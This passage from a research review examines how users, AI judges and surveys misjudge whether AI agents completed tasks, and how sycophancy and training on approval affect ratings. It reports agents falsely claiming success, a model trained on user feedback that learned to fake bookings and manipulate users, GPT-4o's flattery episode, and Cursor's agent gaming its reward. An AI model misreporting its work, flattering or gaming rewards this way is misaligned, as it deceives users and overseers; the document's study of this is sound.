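Advani also asked five language models to judge from the runs whether each task had succeeded. None did much better than guessing at telling false successes from real ones, and the best AUC was 0.64. The test was harder than GAUGE's, where the judge reached 0.73, because it left out the failures that agents admitted.

In a small experiment, a model took records of tasks where an agent had failed and admitted it, and rewrote only the last message as a confident claim of success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. People may react differently, but a customer has less evidence than these judges, who could also read the agent's commands.

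A much simpler program, which learned which words tend to go with false success, had an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. A company could use it to decide which tasks to check more often, but it isn't accurate enough to replace an outcome check. It would also need new examples for each kind of business, because its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

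*PersonaCUABench* has evidence on how users respond to misreports, though its users were simulated. Li and colleagues looked at runs that scored lower with a simulated user's wording than with the benchmark's own. Among these runs, the agent's final reply didn't match the outcome in 45% of those that involved finding information and 26% of those that involved doing something on a website. Information tasks are harder for users to check because they would have to read the pages the agent cites.

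On the website tasks, the researchers excluded runs in which the agent had stopped at the user's request, which left 205 failures. The simulated users judged the task done in 55% of the 75 runs with a misleading reply and in 41% of the 130 with an accurate one. This 14-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The 41% is perhaps more surprising, because those users thought the task was done despite receiving an accurate report.

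Specificity across all 205 failures was 54% at handover, and still only 73% once the users had seen what had changed on the site.

The simulated users were also often unhappy with work that passed the check. Of 646 runs that met every requirement, only 62.7% got the top rating, and 25.9% got 3 out of 5 or less. With the benchmark's own wording, 84.1% of fully successful runs got the top rating. The simulated users often added wishes of their own, which the check ignored, so a low rating wasn't necessarily a mistake. But counting only top ratings as successes would give a sensitivity of 63% here. Two people who rated some of the same runs matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37% of the time, so real users might well produce different figures.

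### Callers looking for a pub

The best measurements of how often real people misjudge whether a task was done come from telephone systems built long before today's agents. For *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues paid people to call a system that gave information about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. Each caller had an assigned task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, callers pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The researchers then compared the assigned task with what the system had provided.

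| System | Calls | Callers reporting success | Tasks fully completed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose its actions at random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 74% |
| Learned from callers' answers during the trial | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 43% |
| Trained beforehand on simulated callers | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 32% |

Callers were best at spotting failures in the worst system. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failure is easy to recognize when a system behaves irrationally. Early in the trial, for example, one caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number instead. When the system behaved sensibly, callers had more trouble recognizing failures and leaned towards reporting success.

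This is a problem for a company that wants to measure error rates on one system and reuse them on another. Correcting the third system's 85.7% with the second system's error rates gives a success rate of 78%, but the check found 64%. Using the random system's error rates gives 111%.

However, the check was too strict. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller whose task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller asked only for the phone number, got it and reported success, but the check recorded a failure because the system had never mentioned the address. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) say in *Learning from Real Users* that, in their experience, paid callers depart from the assigned task in this way at least 20% of the time.

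Calls like this could change the specificity estimates considerably. If they made up a fifth of all calls to the second system, the callers reported success in every one, and the system did nothing wrong in them, specificity for the remaining failures would be 76% instead of 43%. The same adjustment raises the third system's figure from 32% to 71%, which narrows the gap between the two systems from 11 percentage points to 5. The adjustment is rough, but it shows how far an estimate of users' mistakes can depend on mistakes in the check.

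For later experiments, the same Cambridge group reported only how often the caller and the check agreed. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, the two agreed in 1,081 of 1,274 calls (85%). To collect 500 calls in which the two agreed, the group needed about 850 calls in the 2015 study (59%) and about 700 in the 2016 study (71%).

Agreement alone doesn't give sensitivity or specificity. If 90% of calls succeed, a caller who presses 1 every time will agree with the check 90% of the time without recognizing any failures. The 2016 paper reports that callers often claimed success when the check recorded a failure, which suggests specificity was lower than sensitivity. It also notes that real users may answer more consistently than paid ones, because someone who wants to eat at the restaurant is less likely to forget to ask where it is.

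### Ratings after a failed task

In usability tests, researchers watch people try to do tasks with software and then ask them how it went. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* combines 19,576 attempts at 677 tasks from 53 of these tests. People failed 5,594 times, and after 14% of those failures they gave the highest possible rating for ease or satisfaction.

If a company counted only the top rating as a success, specificity would be 86% but sensitivity only 27%. Counting ratings at least 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest, which includes 6 out of 7 but not 4 out of 5, gives a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 73%. A company using that rule would estimate a success rate of 44%, when 71% of attempts had actually succeeded. Lowering the cutoff to 70%, so that 4 out of 5 also counts, reduces specificity to 67.5%.

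The error here is the opposite of the one in the telephone study. The ratings make the software look worse than it was because many people succeeded but didn't find the task especially easy. Nobody had asked them whether they succeeded, so their ratings weren't mistakes about the outcome. But Sauro thinks one major reason for high ratings after failures is that people don't always know they have failed.

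Extreme ratings were more informative. People had succeeded in 83% of the attempts that got the top rating and in 22% of those that got the lowest. A company could reasonably treat a rating of 1 out of 5 as a sign that something went wrong and look into it, even if it didn't trust the average.

### Programmers' judgments of AI help

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) found that programmers' preferences among language models' responses did not correlate with their performance, even though programmers, as experts, might be expected to judge an AI system's work well. In the study, 243 programmers wrote code with help from one of seven models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat. Models that did better on benchmarks made people more productive, though by more or less than the benchmark scores would suggest.

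Sensitivity and specificity don't apply here, because the programmers weren't reporting whether each task had succeeded. The result is still relevant to the PULSE study, in which users and benchmarks disagreed about GPT-5. *The RealHumanEval* also measured productivity, and the benchmarks matched productivity more closely than the programmers' preferences did. But a programmer may have good reasons to prefer a model that doesn't make them faster, such as clearer explanations.

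In a trial in early 2025, METR compared developers' perceived speed with their measured speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

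These developers could tell whether they had finished a task, but they couldn't see how long it would have taken without AI. Users have to compare against that unseen time to answer a survey question like "Did the agent save you time?", and even experts with years of experience on their own projects got the comparison wrong.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Because the true effect is so uncertain, the second trial can't show whether developers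 have become better at judging their own speed.

The answers also depend on what developers are asked to estimate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building a dashboard, that would have taken a long time by hand but aren't worth much. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been correcting for the known bias, or overcorrecting.

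### The failures that users do notice

In defense of surveys, users do detect many failures. Callers recognized about three-quarters of the random system's failures, and may have recognized a similar share of the better systems' failures if the check was too strict. Most people who gave software the lowest rating had failed.

Users who trust an agent's claim that a task was done will usually be right if the agent is good at its job. In the τ²-bench runs, 8,146 succeeded and 616 failed although the agent claimed success. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 93% of all such claims were true. But users who rely on these claims can't help the company find the 7% that are false.

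Users seem best able to tell whether a task was done in three situations. The first is when the agent says that it has failed, as it did in at least 44% of the failed τ²-bench runs. The second is when the agent visibly malfunctions, for example by ignoring a question or repeating itself. The third is when users can see the result and know what it should look like, as with a phone that should connect or an email that should be short.

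The survey adds the least in the first two situations, because a company can find admitted failures and many breakdowns by reading its own transcripts. It is most useful in the last, because the company often can't see the result itself. For example, its records may show that a customer's line is active when the customer's phone still has no signal. An outcome check that relied on those records would count the task as done, but the customer would correctly report that it wasn't.

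For refunds, bookings and cancellations, the company can look up the result before the customer can see it. It could delay the customer survey until a refund should have arrived, but by then it could have checked every refund in its own system.

Work that takes expertise is the hardest to check. For example, neither the user's report nor a simple database lookup can show whether a lease summary is right, so the company would have to pay a specialist to review a sample of the summaries.

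A company that still wants to correct its survey would need separate error rates for each kind of task. To estimate a specificity of 70% to within about nine points, it needs about 100 failed tasks whose users answered the survey. If 80% of its tasks succeed, it has to check about 500 tasks with survey answers to find that many failures, or about 1,500 to cover three kinds of task.

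## Whether agreeable agents earn better ratings

An update that makes an agent sound more reassuring could change its users' error rates without changing what the agent gets done. Suppose an agent succeeds at 77.8% of its tasks, and its users recognize 95% of successes and 50% of failures, so they report 85% success. The company then releases a more reassuring version that succeeds exactly as often, but users now recognize only 30% of its failures. The reported success rate becomes

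0.95 × 0.778 + 0.70 × 0.222 = 0.894

The survey result has risen by 4.4 points, although the agent completed no more tasks. If the company corrects the new figure of 89.4% using the misclassification formula with the old error rates, it gets 87.7%, and the false gain grows from 4.4 points to almost 10.

An agreeable manner could also raise satisfaction ratings even among users who know exactly what happened. Most research on agreeable AI concerns satisfaction ratings, and very little of it tests whether users misjudge what the agent did.

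### Experiments that varied how much the AI agreed

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

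Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Making the replies warmer and more human had almost no effect on the ratings, so participants seem to have rewarded the verdict more than the tone.

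Participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition and instead compared being told "you were right" with being told "you were wrong". People evidently give lower ratings to an AI that disapproves of them, but a company also needs to know whether more flattery than usual raises ratings above their usual level.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) includes the missing comparison. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and the others were told, respectively, to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, and to agree almost regardless of the facts. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. The accuracy figures below come from a benchmark in which a user repeatedly pushes for a different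 answer.

| Version | Accuracy after the user pushes back | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agrees almost regardless | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other. But they were no more satisfied with the two sycophantic versions than with the ordinary one, even though one of the sycophantic versions gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

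In a second study, 198 other people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions, so the accuracy-first version apparently helped as much as the others. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the AI's tone along with its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed.

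*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people slightly disliked a more sycophantic chatbot. The researchers gave 1,500 people decisions that economists often study, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Before the chat, they asked each person which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and a version told to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely. Participants rated the second version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

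These results are consistent if ratings fall when an AI agrees less than people are used to, but don't rise when it agrees more. Existing products may already be about as agreeable as users want. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no upward trend since 2024.

If that pattern also holds for agents, the greater danger is that a company will penalize changes that make its agent more candid. For example, if the company fixes the reassuring agent so that users again recognize half of its failures, reported success falls from 89.4% to 85%, and a manager who sees only the dashboard may undo the fix.

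### When users notice flattery

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to match the user's. Changing position made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but had the opposite effect when the chatbot sounded neutral. This suggests that users penalize obvious flattery but reward agreement that looks like independent judgment.

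This matters for agents because an agent can falsely report that a task is complete without flattering the user. A customer may be put off by "What a great question!" and still believe "Your refund has been issued." If Sun's result carries over to agents, making an agent less gushing could make its mistaken claims more convincing.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts by ChatGPT users. Some users had stopped trusting ChatGPT's praise once they realized it would validate almost anything. Others welcomed the validation, and some compared it to established methods in psychotherapy. Such posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they can't show how many users notice flattery or lower their ratings because of it.

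Users may also learn to discount an agreeable AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. After talking to a more sycophantic version, the two groups were about as far apart as people who had no chat, perhaps because it flattered them more than they were used to.

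The same could happen with an agent's reassurances. Customers who have twice waited for refunds that never came may stop believing the third message, and specificity would rise again. A company's error rates could therefore change as its users gain experience, even if the agent stays the same.

### Ratings of real conversations

The best evidence from real use comes from Claude users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 of these rated interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, by their "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Examples include an AI confirming someone's theory that they are under surveillance, or writing a message to an estranged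 partner that the user sends word for word.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. The share fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgments, often with regret. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, much like the customer who wrongly expects a refund.

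The drop in ratings after regretted actions is less informative than it looks, because the classifier identified many of these cases from expressions of regret in the conversation, and people who write "I regretted it instantly" are likely to give a thumbs down. The finding still fits the argument for asking users later.

Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who bring relationship problems to an AI may be generous raters, though the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area they studied. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. Anthropic adds that people who give feedback may not be typical, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented.

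The risky conversations became more common in the feedback over the year, and the researchers can't say why. They suggest that Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people submitted feedback to complain about them, and personal conversations made up more of what remained. If so, the approval rates at the start and end of the year are based on different mixtures of conversations. The same could happen to any company whose agent improves.

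### What happens when developers train on approval

Researchers set how agreeable the AI would be in the experiments above, but when a developer trains a model on users' approval, the training process determines this. It strengthens any behaviour that tends to earn approval, including behaviour nobody asked for.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed data in which people had chosen the more helpful of two AI responses, and used 23 features of the responses to predict the choice. Responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases were more likely to be chosen, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors. But people also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

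A 2026 paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, makes the first of these findings look weaker. The researchers graded how strongly responses in three collections of human choices validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the collection that the 2023 study had drawn on, people preferred the more validating response 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

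The collections differed most when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favoured the less validating one. The two groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible. But the preference for flattery evidently varies, so not every rating system has to reflect it.

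### The booking experiment

One training experiment resembles the situation of a company with a deployed agent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one set of tasks, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error.

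The model at first reported errors honestly. After training, it often said that the booking had succeeded. In other cases, without mentioning the failure, it tried to put the user off the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In separate tasks where users asked for personal advice, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize those users and behave badly only with them. A company that spot-checked a few dozen conversations would probably miss this.

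Training made false reports more common here because users couldn't see the result and gave feedback immediately. Many customer service agents work under the same conditions. But the users were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The simulated users also never found out about the missing flight, whereas a real customer eventually would, and might complain or take their business elsewhere.

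### A disputed experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models either to answer questions about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write programs. The reward was an automatic stand-in for human approval. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, but correctness hardly changed.

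The table gives the specificity of the judges' verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Specificity before training | Specificity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Questions; a model of votes on Chatbot Arena | 53% | 30% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

The second row nearly matches the invented fall from 50% to 30% at the start of this section, but it is also the row with the most serious doubts. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. In 86% to 88% of examples, the passage shown to the model in training was cut too short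 to determine the answer. They argue that a model that can't learn to answer correctly will naturally learn to persuade instead.

When they fixed these faults in the Chatbot Arena version, they no longer found evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the programming experiment. In that experiment, the reward came from simple tests and the human judges also relied mostly on simple tests, so the model was in effect trained on the kind of check the judges would use. That result may still hold, but it comes from ten student judges.

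Chandna and colleagues say they are not questioning the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Carroll had helped lead the booking experiment. But the critique removes the best published estimate of how much such training lowers specificity in real people.

Developers can also weaken the effect by not using raw ratings as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, which scores responses during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Picking the responses it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were, although users' raw thumbs ratings appeared to favour them. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so this is only a rough comparison.

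### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used ratings from users both to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 and to help decide whether to release it. The company believes that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small A/B test before the launch also measured thumbs ratings, along with preferences between pairs of responses and patterns of use, and the results favoured the new version.

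Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its other evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company has since said it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

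The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the training, it relied on users' thumbs up. A model that has learned to earn them will probably do well in such a test, whether or not it has become more useful. Catching the error before release required a measure that flattery couldn't improve.

However, users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored their feedback after the release, among other signals, over the weekend. These users were a large and varied group who could write what they thought, and they evidently told the company something it had not learned from the small trial. The episode is therefore better evidence against relying on aggregate approval than against listening to users.

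### Choosing the best-rated version

A company that never trains on ratings can still make its agent more reassuring by repeatedly releasing whichever version scores best. For example, the company might test two updates to the agent that succeeds at 77.8% of its tasks, with users who recognize 95% of successes and 50% of failures. The first update raises true success by two points, which adds only 0.9 points to the reported success rate. The second completes no extra tasks, but its wording leads users to recognize only 45% of failures, which adds 1.1 points, so the company releases the second.

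After four such releases, specificity has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the rate of success reported in the survey is 89.4%. Nobody trained the agent to mislead, and the company based each decision on the evidence it had. Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't help, because users of the second version really do report more success.

Unlike the employers who inflated freelancers' ratings, these users may be entirely sincere.

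### Training on what users do

Cursor trains its programming agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a reward based on users' behaviour rather than star or thumb ratings. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

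The training went wrong in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. This is a form of nonresponse bias in which the agent selects which results are missing, and Cursor fixed it by counting the invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

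Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than on a benchmark, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". The argument is convincing for failures that users notice quickly, but most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, and a bug that appears months later will not affect the reward. In both of its examples, Cursor found the problem by examining its own data and the agent's behaviour, and neither example involved flattery.

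A company that releases a new version every few hours would also find it impractical to measure users' error rates for each one, so it would need to check a few outcomes continuously.

Memory raises a related difficulty because the same version of an agent may behave differently with different customers. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. If an agent knows more about its regular customers, it may be more agreeable with them than with new ones, and error rates measured on one group may not apply to the other.

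### Ratings that resist flattery

The studies suggest several ways to reduce the effect of an agent's agreeable manner on ratings, but none tested them on agents that carry out tasks. Besides delaying the survey, a company can ask a varied panel instead of relying on users who choose to give a rating, and look separately at cases where the user was mistaken or the agent had to refuse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling and balancing for training data, and the same reasoning applies to surveys.

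Another approach is to give the answer consequences for the person answering. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and acted on the answer for some of them. Participants did not favour the more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy did make people more inclined to return in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but those experiments asked only about intentions. The two studies also differed in the levels of sycophancy they compared, so the consequences may not explain the difference in results.

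### From advice to completed tasks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns conversations, on topics such as quarrels, policy questions, investments and emails. In most cases, there was no database to show whether the AI had succeeded. An agent that issues refunds has fewer opportunities to flatter, and its customers can check whether they got their money. They may forgive a cold message if the refund arrives, but friendliness probably won't make up for a missing refund once they notice it.

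However, the customer often has to answer before finding out whether the task was completed. A reassuring agent would then probably get more mistaken "yes" answers, but this is still an inference because the booking experiment used simulated users, the disputed experiment used paid judges, and the research on Claude's ratings didn't check whether tasks were complete.

A company could test this by giving the same agent two styles of closing message, one plain and one reassuring, assigning them to users at random, and checking the outcome of every task whose user answered the survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 50% to 30%, it would need about 93 failed tasks with survey answers for each style. If 22% of tasks fail and 5% of users answer, that takes about 8,400 tasks per style. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would complete enough tasks for both styles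 in less than two months.

Smaller effects are much harder to find. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 answered failures and 140,000 tasks for each style. Yet in the example of the two updates, a fall of that size led the company to choose the wrong update.
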